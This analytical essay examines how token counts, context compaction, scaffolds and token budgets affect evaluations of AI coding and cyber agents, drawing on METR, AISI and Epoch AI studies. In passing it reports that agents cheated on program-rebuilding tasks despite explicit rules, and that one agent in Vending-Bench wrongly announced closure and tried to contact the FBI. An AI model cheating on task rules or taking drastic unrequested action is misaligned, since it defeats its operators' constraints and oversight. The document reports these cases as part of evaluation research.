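Context management can roughly halve a coding agent's cost with little change in its success rate. Lindenbauer and colleagues tested five model configurations on SWE-bench Verified. With its full history in context, Qwen3-Coder 480B solved 53.4% of problems at an average cost of $1.29 per problem. It solved 54.8% at $0.61 per problem when the scaffold hid all but the latest ten tool results, and 53.8% at $0.64 when the scaffold summarized earlier history instead. These differences in success rate are well within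 the margin of error.

Gemini 2.5 Flash lost more accuracy. With reasoning turned on, it solved 40.4% of the problems with the whole record, 36.4% with hidden results and 31.4% with summaries, although both methods more than halved its cost. The best number of results to keep also depended on the scaffold. Keeping ten worked well in SWE-agent but did much worse in OpenHands, whose record includes failed attempts that SWE-agent removes.

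Summaries also made some runs longer. Qwen3-Coder took about 15% more turns with summaries than with its full record. The researchers suggest that a summary can obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. Writing the summaries accounted for up to 7.2% of a run's cost.

Training can change how well an agent works when its task is split across shorter contexts. Sun and colleagues let a 36-billion-parameter model use either one context of 327,680 tokens or ten of 32,768, with sub-agents. They tested it on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents. Before any extra training, the model answered 47.8% of questions with the single context and 42.0% with sub-agents. After the same standard reinforcement learning, it answered 54.0% with the single context and 56.7% with sub-agents. A special training method that penalized the agent for doing lengthy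 work in its main thread raised the sub-agent score to 62.0%.

The gain therefore came largely from training the agent to delegate, which also led it to make more tool calls. It made 19.2 calls per question, compared with 10.2 for the trained single-context agent. On SWE-bench Verified, it made 96.5 calls compared with 55.4, and solved about the same share of problems (58.0% compared with 57.4%). Both agents had the same limit of 327,680 tokens, but that limit counts each token once, so their total input could still differ greatly.

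Context management does not always add steps. *RECAP* (2026) trained agents to write better summaries as well as to complete the task, and reports higher success with fewer tool calls and fewer tokens. A faulty summary, however, can make an agent repeat work. In one training run that *T1* (2026) describes, a mismatch between the context limit and the requested summary length caused 98.3% of full summaries to fail. The scaffold fell back on a short fragment of the record, the agents redid finished work, and the average attempt grew from 22 turns to 30. An evaluator who saw only the token totals might have concluded that the tasks had become harder.

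### What summaries leave out

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test with recent models, in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They used one scaffold, OpenCode, and varied the compaction method and the threshold, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The agents had to reproduce machine-learning papers, rebuild existing programs and train small language models.

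Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same at every compaction threshold, even the lowest, where GPT-5.4 compacted its context about 15 times per run. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on the paper tasks with a threshold of 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 with thresholds of 260,000 and above. The study covered only a few tasks from each benchmark, with two runs per setting, so it could have missed moderate effects.

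No method consistently beat an ordinary summary written by the model itself. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on the paper tasks fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while any change in Claude Opus 4.6's score was within the margin of error. Saving the full record to a file, which in principle loses nothing, did not help either model and lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score to about 0.24.

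Salle and colleagues think the large-window models did well partly because the goal of these tasks never changes and the agent's work stays on disk, where the agent can reread it. Instructions that exist only in the conversation are easier to lose. The program-rebuilding tasks came with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary left out about one of these rules and the tenth left out about two, even though the summarizing prompt included an instruction to keep constraints.

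Agents started cheating before the first compaction, so losing the rules to compaction did not explain when they cheated. But an agent can keep its score while forgetting what it was told not to do, and a horizon based only on scores would not show this. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of users' requirements about what to build, but about 36% of their instructions about how to work.

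### METR's tests of other scaffolds

These differences between scaffolds also affect human-time horizons. Using its usual scaffold, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR also tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold and a simple scaffold with automatic compaction. Both seemed to do worse, and the estimate with the Codex scaffold was below an hour.

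This result was surprising because OpenAI had trained the model to use compaction, but the comparison was preliminary. METR could not run the scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, suspected that Codex was designed for somewhat different work, and had spent much less time improving the compaction scaffold than its own. The result is weak evidence about compaction, but it suggests that the choice of scaffold can change a horizon severalfold.

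A later comparison found much smaller differences. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex, and compared each with one of METR's own scaffolds. When METR resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples and Codex did so in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

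METR suggests that companies build these products mainly for people who check in on the agent as it works, whereas METR's tests run without human input. For example, GPT-5 with Codex ended many runs by offering to do more work, though there was no user.

### What to report with a token count

A report should give separate totals for each kind of token, the number of model calls and the peak context. It should also name the scaffold and its version, and state when the scaffold shortens the context, how often this happened, what it removes and which model writes any summaries. The totals should include any sub-agents. If there is a token budget, the report should state whether it applies to the whole run or resets after each compaction.

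According to AWS's *Compaction*, the documentation for Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, the main input and output token totals in the usage figures exclude the compaction step. In the 100-call example, they would omit the summarizing call's 130,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. To get the full count, the evaluator has to add up the entries for every step, including compaction.

Evaluators can also overcount tokens if they rely on the saved record. UK AISI notes that Inspect keeps the complete history even when it sends the model a shortened version. An evaluator who reconstructs the input from that history would count 10.9 million tokens for a run that used 6.6 million.

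Evaluators also need to read the summaries to judge what an agent knew at each point, but OpenAI returns the compacted state in encrypted form. A report can still list each compaction and the context size before and after it, though nobody outside the company can check whether an important instruction was kept.

Even complete counts may not be comparable across models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used more tokens per action in METR's scaffold because OpenAI's interface for it had no setting for generating several responses in one call. METR gave the model a larger budget to compensate. It warns that directly comparing token use between models can be misleading when their interfaces and scaffolds differ.

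## Using tokens as the measure of a task's length

Benchmark developers sometimes describe a long task by the number of tokens or tool calls that a run takes, with little or no reference to human time. A large total can mean that the task required a lot of work, but it can also result from the scaffold's settings, the model's usual behavior or the point at which the evaluator stopped the run.

### Benchmarks and runs described by their tokens

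Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, had agents run a simulated vending-machine business. The agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, ordered stock by email, filled the machine and set prices. Each step was simple, but keeping the business going was hard. Most runs used about 25 million tokens over 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, and its worst run lost money, ending at $476. The one person who tried the task spent five hours on it and finished with a net worth of $844.

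The total of 25 million tokens depends heavily on the researchers' settings. At each call, the scaffold sent the model the last 30,000 tokens of the record. If about half of the 2,000 messages were the model's, the run had about 1,000 calls of up to 30,000 tokens each, or at most about 30 million tokens. With a 60,000-token limit, the same run could have used nearly twice as many. Some of the tokens also went to things other than running the business. Every model eventually stopped making sales, on average after 82% of the simulated days for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and after 16% for Gemini 2.0 Pro. In one run, Sonnet wrongly decided that the business had failed, announced its closure and tried to contact the FBI when it was still charged the daily fee.

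*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from later that year, required agents to discover hidden rules by experiment, for example by crossbreeding imaginary organisms to learn how they inherit traits. Luo, Zhang and colleagues report that its standard runs averaged more than 35,000 tokens and 60 tool calls, and its heaviest more than 200,000 tokens and 400 calls. The models they tested scored below people.

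These figures aren't directly comparable with Vending-Bench's 25 million, because Luo and colleagues measure the length of the record, which counts each token once. If a record grows evenly to 35,000 tokens over 60 calls, the model processes about a million input tokens in total. The length of the record also varied between models that did the same number of experiments. In an environment where agents had 50 steps to work out how a system transforms sequences of letters, Kimi-K2's records averaged 28,000 tokens and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 64,000. When DeepSeek-V3 could decide for itself when to stop breeding organisms, its average record shrank from 61,000 tokens to 11,000, and its score rose slightly.

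Tool calls are a weaker guide to the amount of processing than model calls, because a model can request several tools at once. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) compared both counts with token use for 27 models on 191 tasks. For the median model, the rank correlation with tokens was 0.96 for model calls and 0.88 for tool calls. Even model calls can be a poor guide when the agents differ. On the Kotlin Benchmark, which tests coding agents on Kotlin programming tasks, the agent Junie averaged 82 steps and 1.13 million tokens per task, while Claude Code with Opus 5.5 averaged 24 steps and 1.42 million tokens.

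### MirrorCode

MirrorCode, which the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, has some of the largest token budgets of any public benchmark. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet, but it can run the original, read the documentation and study example inputs. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, the 25 target programs include Unix utilities, interpreters and cryptography tools. The agent's version must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, about a third of these tests are hidden, so the agent can't pass by storing a list of answers.

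In the original study, each attempt had a budget of 1 billion tokens, except on the largest programs. Epoch AI's current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, and the scaffold compacts the record when it exceeds the model's context window. One run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

The best-known result is for gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, which Epoch AI calls nearly perfect, but a MirrorCode task is solved only if every test passes.

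Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives Opus 4.7 a solve rate of 56%, the highest at the launch in June. According to the study's results, quoted in *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026), 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run across all models, and four more had a run that passed over 99% of the tests. Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, a configuration language of 61,000 lines. The agents had the most trouble with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code.

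These results show that agents can make productive use of very large numbers of tokens, but they don't give a precise conversion between tokens and human time. The human times are estimates, and the high end of the range for gotree is more than eight times the low end. The models had probably also seen the original programs in training. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of being memorized and failed to rebuild others that did. It concludes that memorization didn't dominate the results but can't rule out that it helped.

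### The fewest tokens that solve a task

An evaluator can define a task's token length as the fewest tokens any observed agent has used to solve it. This excludes failed runs and much of the waste in successful ones.

Tokens can measure a task's length only if the task requires a certain amount of work. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* notes that a token count may be large because the task is large or because someone is using more tokens on the same task to raise the chance of success. It adds that for some tasks, such as software projects, it may not be possible to reduce the token count by much. For example, if rebuilding gotree takes 16,000 lines of code at about ten tokens a line, writing it once takes roughly 160,000 output tokens, before the agent tests or corrects anything. A more compact program would lower that minimum, but even a good agent can't avoid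 it altogether.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, also provides some statistical support for using tokens to measure a task's length. It found that, in two agent evaluations, the number of tokens used before success on a given task varied within a narrow range on a logarithmic scale. An agent with a budget well below that range will rarely succeed, however many times it tries, so several short attempts can't always replace one long one.

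AISI compared token lengths with human time in July 2026. AISI's *More compute, more capability* covers 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks, in which the agent has to break into a system or solve a similar puzzle to find a hidden piece of text. The software data came from 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and the cybersecurity data from 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. In both sets, the tasks that took people longer tended to need more tokens, even in the cheapest successful run. AISI describes the relation as a power law:

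$$\text{tokens} \approx c\,t^{\,k}$$

Here *t* is the human time, *c* is a scaling constant, and the exponent *k* is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens if *k* is 1.0, and about five times as many (10^0.7) if *k* is 0.7.

AISI stresses that individual tasks vary considerably around the trend. This helps reconcile its result with the weak correlation that Bai and colleagues found between token use and experts' time ratings. In their data, 11% of the problems rated at over an hour took fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes. Only three of their 500 problems were rated above four hours, so nearly all fell within a fairly narrow range, where differences between tasks of similar length can hide a trend. Bai and colleagues also used average token counts, which include failed and wasteful runs. AISI's data cover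 a much wider range of lengths, which makes a trend easier to see, but the trend doesn't therefore better predict whether a 20-minute task will need more tokens than a 40-minute one.

### The rule of thumb grows too fast

AISI also gives a rule of thumb that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that a person could do in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. This rule doesn't fit the exponent. The table shows how much the token count should grow under the rule and under the exponent, taking a week as 40 working hours.

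| Human time | Growth in time | Tokens if *k* = 0.7 | Tokens if *k* = 1.0 | Tokens by the rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute to hour | 60 times | 18 times | 60 times | about 1,000 times |
| Hour to week | 40 times | 13 times | 40 times | about 1,000 times |
| Minute to week | 2,400 times | 230 times | 2,400 times | about 1 million times |

For token use to increase a millionfold between a one-minute task and a one-week task, the exponent would have to be about 1.8. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even if the one-minute task took 9,000 tokens and the one-week task only 1 billion, the increase would be over 100,000-fold.

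The direction of the regression might account for part of the gap. A regression that predicts tokens from human time gives a different line from one that predicts human time from tokens, because each treats the scatter as error in the quantity it predicts. If AISI's exponent came from predicting human time, inverting the equation would make tokens grow with human time to the power of 1.0 to 1.4, so ten times the human time would need 10 to 27 times the tokens. If a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens, a week-long task would then take between 12 million and about 340 million, still short of billions. AISI doesn't state which direction it used and lists the full analysis as forthcoming, but it describes compute as rising in proportion to human time, which suggests that it predicted tokens.

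The week in the rule is probably outside the range of the fitted data, because METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, according to Nguyen and Fithian. AISI mentions a MirrorCode run that used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. But that is the total for one run with a very large budget, whereas the exponent describes the successes that used the fewest tokens.

How an evaluator counts tokens could also matter. If the number of calls grows in proportion to human time, the same agent could have an exponent near 1 for output tokens and near 2 for total input tokens, unless the scaffold regularly compacts the record. A rule of thumb that combines short and long runs, or different scaffolds, may not follow a single power law.

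Another AISI result gives a rough check. AISI estimates that *The Last Ones*, a simulated attack on a computer network, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per human hour. This agrees with the rule that an hour of human work takes millions of tokens. Scaling up to a 40-hour week, however, gives only about 50 to 60 million tokens for exponents between 0.7 and 1.0. Even at an exponent of 1.0, a task would have to take a person about 17 weeks to reach a billion. The hourly figure is more useful than the weekly one for setting a budget, though here it rests on a single task, and other tasks may lie far from the trend.

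### Why the fitted relation may be off

A task has a token length only if some agent has solved it. Suppose the tasks that take people ten hours need between 5 million and 500 million tokens, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and agents must stop at 50 million. Half of these tasks would then be missing from the data, and the median token length would be about 16 million instead of 50 million. The loss is greatest among the longest tasks, which makes the exponent look smaller than it is.

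The number of attempts has the opposite effect, because the more successful runs a task has, the fewer tokens the shortest one is likely to use. Suppose the token counts of successful runs on a task follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of two. The shortest of five runs would use about 45% as many tokens as a typical run, and the shortest of 100 about 18%. Short tasks have many more successes than long ones because even weak agents can solve them. Their token lengths therefore fall further below the typical count, which makes the exponent look larger. Without knowing how many successes each point is based on, an outsider can't tell which effect is stronger.

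Evaluators could reduce the problem by taking the lowest token count from an equal number of successful runs for each task, or by using the median of the successful runs. They would still have to state which agents they tested, because some need far fewer tokens than others for similar results. On the Kotlin Benchmark, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 solved 68.0% of the tasks using an average of 0.58 million tokens per task. Codex with GPT-6.1 Terra solved 68.3% using 3.83 million.

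The difference between two models can also depend on the kind of task. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tested how well agents organize scattered information. On one family of tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol used about five times as many tokens as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and scored 3.2 points higher. On another, Sol used about four times as many tokens and scored 27.1 points higher. The counts came from different scaffolds, so the ratios are approximate, but no single conversion factor between the two models' tokens would work for both families.

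A better interface can reduce the number of tokens a task takes without changing the model or the task. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled robots through either ordinary tool calls or an interface called PyRUA-Lean. On the tasks it completed both ways, PyRUA-Lean cut the average number of calls from 17.0 to 8.7 and the input from 788,000 tokens to 276,000. Applying AISI's exponents to this reduction would make the tasks seem to have shrunk from roughly three or four hours of human work to one, even though a person would need just as long to do them as before.

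Newer models may also solve the same task with fewer tokens, and AISI expects that the minimum token count could change as models improve. A task's length in tokens should therefore come with a date as well as a list of the agents tested. Human times don't fall with each model release, though they can change too, for instance when people get better tools.

Averages over all runs are even less stable, because they include the loops and retries of failed runs. In *Beyond Task Success*, failed runs made more calls on average than successful ones for every model, and accounted for a larger share of tokens than of tasks. Bai and colleagues found that about half of the file operations by the costlier models, such as Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4, repeated an earlier operation on the same file. If an evaluator used such averages as task lengths, a task could be measured as longer just because a model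 kept rereading one file.

### Many short tasks in one long run

Tokens also add up across separate tasks, while task lengths don't. If a one-hour maths problem takes 2 million tokens, a thousand unrelated problems like it take 2 billion, as many as a very large software project might take. METR would still count each problem as a one-hour task.

Most long projects fall in between. Vending-Bench consists of simple steps, but each day's order depends on earlier sales and on how much money is left. A reader who commented on *The Epoch Brief* argued that MirrorCode's programs are largely collections of separate functions, which an agent can write one at a time with little thought for the overall design. If so, a billion-token run may require less sustained planning than the token count implies. But Epoch AI says the agent has to devise a structure for the whole program, because it can't translate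 the original piece by piece.

METR itself seems to have had doubts about MirrorCode as a source of long tasks. In an exchange in *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, someone who appears to work at METR wrote that MirrorCode's tasks had turned out to be not very representative of those already in METR's suite.

An evaluator could test how far a task can be divided by splitting it among several agents that can't see one another's work, then checking whether the combined result still passes. If it does, the total tokens measure the volume of work, and the largest part that can't be split further is a better measure of the task's length. The token count alone doesn't show how far a task can be divided. Peak context doesn't either, because compaction can keep it low even when every step depends on earlier ones.

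### Human time is an uneven scale too

Human time has problems of its own as a measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time when they replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a curve:

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here *p_j(t)* is the chance that AI *j* succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*. *α_j* is the AI's ability, and *β* is a slope that all the AIs share. The function *f*, which is also the same for every AI, converts human time into difficulty. It can bend or level off but can't decrease. If *f* is a straight line, the equation reduces to METR's formula with a common slope.

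Within that range, human time hardly predicts which tasks an AI will find hard. To check that the flat stretch didn't come from fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups, keeping related tasks together, and predicted the results in each group from the other four. The curve did better on average than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy.

The change matters most for six AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest AIs, the old and new fits nearly coincide, so the flat stretch casts little doubt on recent horizons of several hours. But as Nguyen and Fithian point out, nobody knows whether the nearly straight line above 30 minutes continues for tasks that take weeks. It could level off again or become steeper.

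They also found that the ability values *α_j*, after rescaling, match METR's published horizons almost exactly. They suggest that METR's method may in effect estimate a general level of ability and then express it in hours. If so, the ranking of AIs is sounder than the literal claim that a given AI can do tasks of a particular length.

The flat stretch also complicates AISI's relation. A single exponent across the whole range could obscure a section where token lengths barely rise, or one where they rise while difficulty stays the same. Token use and difficulty don't have to rise together, since copying a long table takes many tokens but little skill, and a short proof can be too hard for every agent.

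Nguyen and Fithian's method can use any number attached to a task, and they suggest that human time may not be the best choice in some fields, such as robotics. Evaluators could use token length instead and test whether success falls steadily as it rises. They would need to measure token length with one group of agents and test the prediction on another, to avoid using an agent's successes to explain those same successes.

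The harder problem is at the top of the scale, where some of the most useful tasks for testing the best agents have no token length because no agent has solved them. An evaluator could use AISI's relation to estimate their token lengths from the human time, but would then still need to time people.

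## Testing an agent at several token budgets

When no agent has solved a task, the task may be too hard or the budget may have been too small. Evaluators can't tell which from a score at a single budget, so some record a capability curve, which shows how the score changes as the agent uses more tokens. METR (2026) notes that a score at one level of spending is enough if the curve flattens early, but is less useful if agents keep improving at high levels of spending.

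### How to build a capability curve

An evaluator can measure success at several token budgets from one set of runs with a large budget, provided the log records how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. In the JSON example, two of the three runs succeeded, after 150,000 and 400,000 tokens. The success rate is therefore zero for budgets below 150,000 tokens, one third from there to 400,000, and two thirds from 400,000 to the limit of one million.

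The most detailed study of these curves is the one by McFadyen and colleagues at AISI, who define them as

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

Here *N* is the number of runs, *s_i* is the score of run *i* (usually 1 for success and 0 for failure), and *κ_i* is the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The last term equals 1 if *κ_i* is within the budget *t*, and 0 otherwise.

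This method assumes that the agent would have acted the same way with a smaller budget. An agent that can see how many tokens it has left might submit an answer sooner, so the curve could understate what it can do with few tokens. The curve also never falls, because a run keeps credit for a correct answer even if the agent later replaces it with a wrong one. When the researchers scored only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks.

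The study covers 12 models and seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) attempted five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench, which has 86 tasks that agents carry out from a command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, from which the researchers took 100 problems in real software projects
- FrontierMath, from which they took 12 expert-level maths problems
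- Humanity's Last Exam, from which they took 100 difficult academic questions
- HealthBench, from which they took 100 hard medical conversations that an AI judge scores against doctors' criteria

The other two benchmarks came from earlier AISI tests. Ten models attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks, and five attempted The Last Ones.

The budgets covered input, output and reasoning tokens, and ranged from 5 million for Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million for The Last Ones. The scaffold compacted long records. In the main experiment, agents could submit up to 999 answers. In one condition, they received only confirmation that each answer had been saved. In the other, they learned whether it was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. Each model had five runs per task in each condition. The researchers ended a run if the agent submitted three or more equivalent answers in a row.

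### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues estimated the largest budget that published tests of each benchmark typically allow, then measured how much the average score rose between that budget and their own limit. To make the benchmarks easier to compare, the last column of the table gives this gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Largest budget tested | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
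|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench gained little because its budget rose by only about a third. Its curve was still climbing almost as fast as FrontierMath's, although this estimate is rough because the range is so short. SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench gained little because their curves were nearly flat. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models.

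AISI later reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are smaller mainly because the table starts at higher budgets, 7.3 million tokens for one benchmark and 16 million for the other. At those budgets, the agents had already made most of the gains that AISI counted.

The 25% is also probably a relative increase, though AISI doesn't say so. AISI gives a similar figure of about 22% for maths and academic tasks, where the study found gains of only about 12 percentage points. FrontierMath scores rose 11.7 points to 62.5%, a relative increase of 23%. The two software benchmarks ended at about 66% on average, so a relative increase of 25% would mean a rise of about 13 points.

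### When a curve counts as flat

To test for a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues look at the second half of the budget. If *y* is the score as a percentage, the rate of improvement at the limit is

$$g = \frac{y(\text{limit}) - y(\text{limit}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

They call remaining growth weak if *g* is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Because log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a curve counts as flat if the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 percentage points.

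This threshold is strict for such small samples. A FrontierMath curve for one model in one condition uses 60 runs, so a single success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points and makes the curve count as rising. On Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, with 500 runs per curve, two late successes are enough. This may explain why, on SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 was still improving only without feedback and Claude Opus 4.6 only with it.

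All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on the cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six plateaued within the typical budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six models plateaued between 64,000 and 5 million tokens.

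An earlier study by AISI and the security company Irregular found a similar difference between generations of models. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, many older models soon stopped improving as the token budget grew, whereas models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

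Newer models' performance may still level off at a large enough token budget. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that performance leveled off past some number of tokens for models from every release period it examined. Models trained with more compute also scored higher at any given inference budget. These findings are compatible with AISI's if newer models plateau at larger budgets.

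### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can have a higher curve because it solves new tasks, solves the same tasks more often, or solves them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, reliability and efficiency. They define reach as the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, which excludes lucky successes. Reliability is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a successful run typically uses.

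They fitted a regression for each measure, controlling for task difficulty. The table shows the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty, with the efficiency results converted from logarithms to percentages.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | no clear change |
| AISI cybersecurity tasks | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
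| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five and efficiency on four. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the cybersecurity tasks, reach and reliability improved more on harder tasks. The FrontierMath figures are the least certain because they rest on only 12 problems.

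Efficiency adds little to a score when the token budget is large. If an older model solves a task with 2 million tokens and a newer one needs only 500,000, both get credit under a limit of 10 million, but only the newer one does under a limit of one million. A fourfold reduction in tokens, like the one on the cybersecurity tasks, could therefore make a large difference to scores when the budget is small.

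The efficiency figures could be misleading because newer models solve harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens. The researchers checked this by comparing only the tasks that every model could solve. The savings remained on the four benchmarks that had shown them, but the reduction on the cybersecurity tasks shrank from 75% to 60%.

These averages don't show that newer models do worse than their predecessors on some tasks. AISI puts the share of such tasks at roughly 10% to 30%, depending on the benchmark.

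### One long run or several short ones

An agent can use 10 million tokens in one run, or in ten separate runs of one million each. AISI calls the first approach serial and the second parallel. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by reanalyzing their existing runs. The table shows the share of tasks solved when one run uses the whole budget and when ten runs split it equally. In the parallel case, a task counts as solved if any of the ten runs solves it.

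| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs start to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

Short runs help most on questions that an agent can answer without tools. Starting over on these questions uses few extra tokens and lets the agent recover from an early mistake. On the other three benchmarks, the agent has to explore files or do calculations in each run before it can succeed, so ten runs do better than one long run only when each has a fairly large budget. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with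 one long one.

The parallel scores apply in practice only if someone can pick out the correct answer. That is easy if the task is to find a password that opens a system, but much harder for a medical question. Without a good way to choose among ten different answers, a user may be no better off than with one.

Grading errors could also account for some of HealthBench's large gain. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it scored above 0.38, but the differences between the AI judge's scores and those of two stronger judges had a standard deviation of about 0.24. The researchers argue that these errors cancel out because scores are too high as often as they are too low. But when only the best of ten attempts counts, a score that is too high can turn a failure into a success, while a score that is too low often makes no difference. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve,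 an answer that should score 0.25 has about a 29% chance of passing, and there is about a 97% chance that at least one of ten such answers passes. The effect would be smaller if the judge tended to repeat the same error across attempts at a question.

Grading errors can't explain the gain on Humanity's Last Exam. In the sample that the researchers checked, the judge wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers. That error rate would raise the score for ten attempts by at most about half a point.

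### Telling the agent whether its answer is correct

Allowing agents to submit more than one answer raised scores on all five benchmarks in the main experiment. The gains ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Most of the gain came within three submissions on FrontierMath and HealthBench, but took 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam.

Repeated submissions raised the HealthBench score by 14.2 points, even though its curve was nearly flat beyond 16,000 tokens. This is probably because the answers are short enough for an agent to submit several within the typical budget.

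Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Repeated submissions added 25.2 points when agents learned whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when they didn't. Feedback also helped on SWE-Bench Pro, where the gains were 16.0 points with it and 12.7 without. The researchers found that feedback had no significant effect on eventual success in the other three benchmarks.

Feedback did not usually reduce the number of submissions agents needed to reach a correct answer. On Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, successful runs with feedback took slightly more submissions on average. The researchers suggest that feedback keeps agents searching when they might otherwise settle on a wrong answer.

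This feedback resembles real use more closely when the agent could have checked its own answers. A programmer can run code, a mathematician can sometimes check a formal proof by computer, and an attacker can see whether a password works. Someone with a difficult academic question usually has no one to tell them repeatedly that their answer is wrong. SWE-Bench Pro falls between these cases. A developer can run a project's existing tests, but in this study the feedback came from the same tests that determined the final score.

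Even without the feedback, the score isn't fully realistic, because the researchers still gave credit if any submission was correct. A user would benefit from a correct submission only if they knew which one to choose. To estimate how useful an agent would be to someone who can't check its work, an evaluator should score the answer the agent presents as final. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the lost performance on some benchmarks.

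### Simulated attacks on computer networks

Results on The Last Ones, a simulated cyber attack, show how the largest useful budget can change within a few months. AISI introduced the attack in *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026). The agent has to complete 32 steps, such as stealing login details and moving from one machine to another. AISI records how many steps it completes, so even a failed run shows how far the agent got.

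AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Its average was still rising at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to keep rising with a larger budget.

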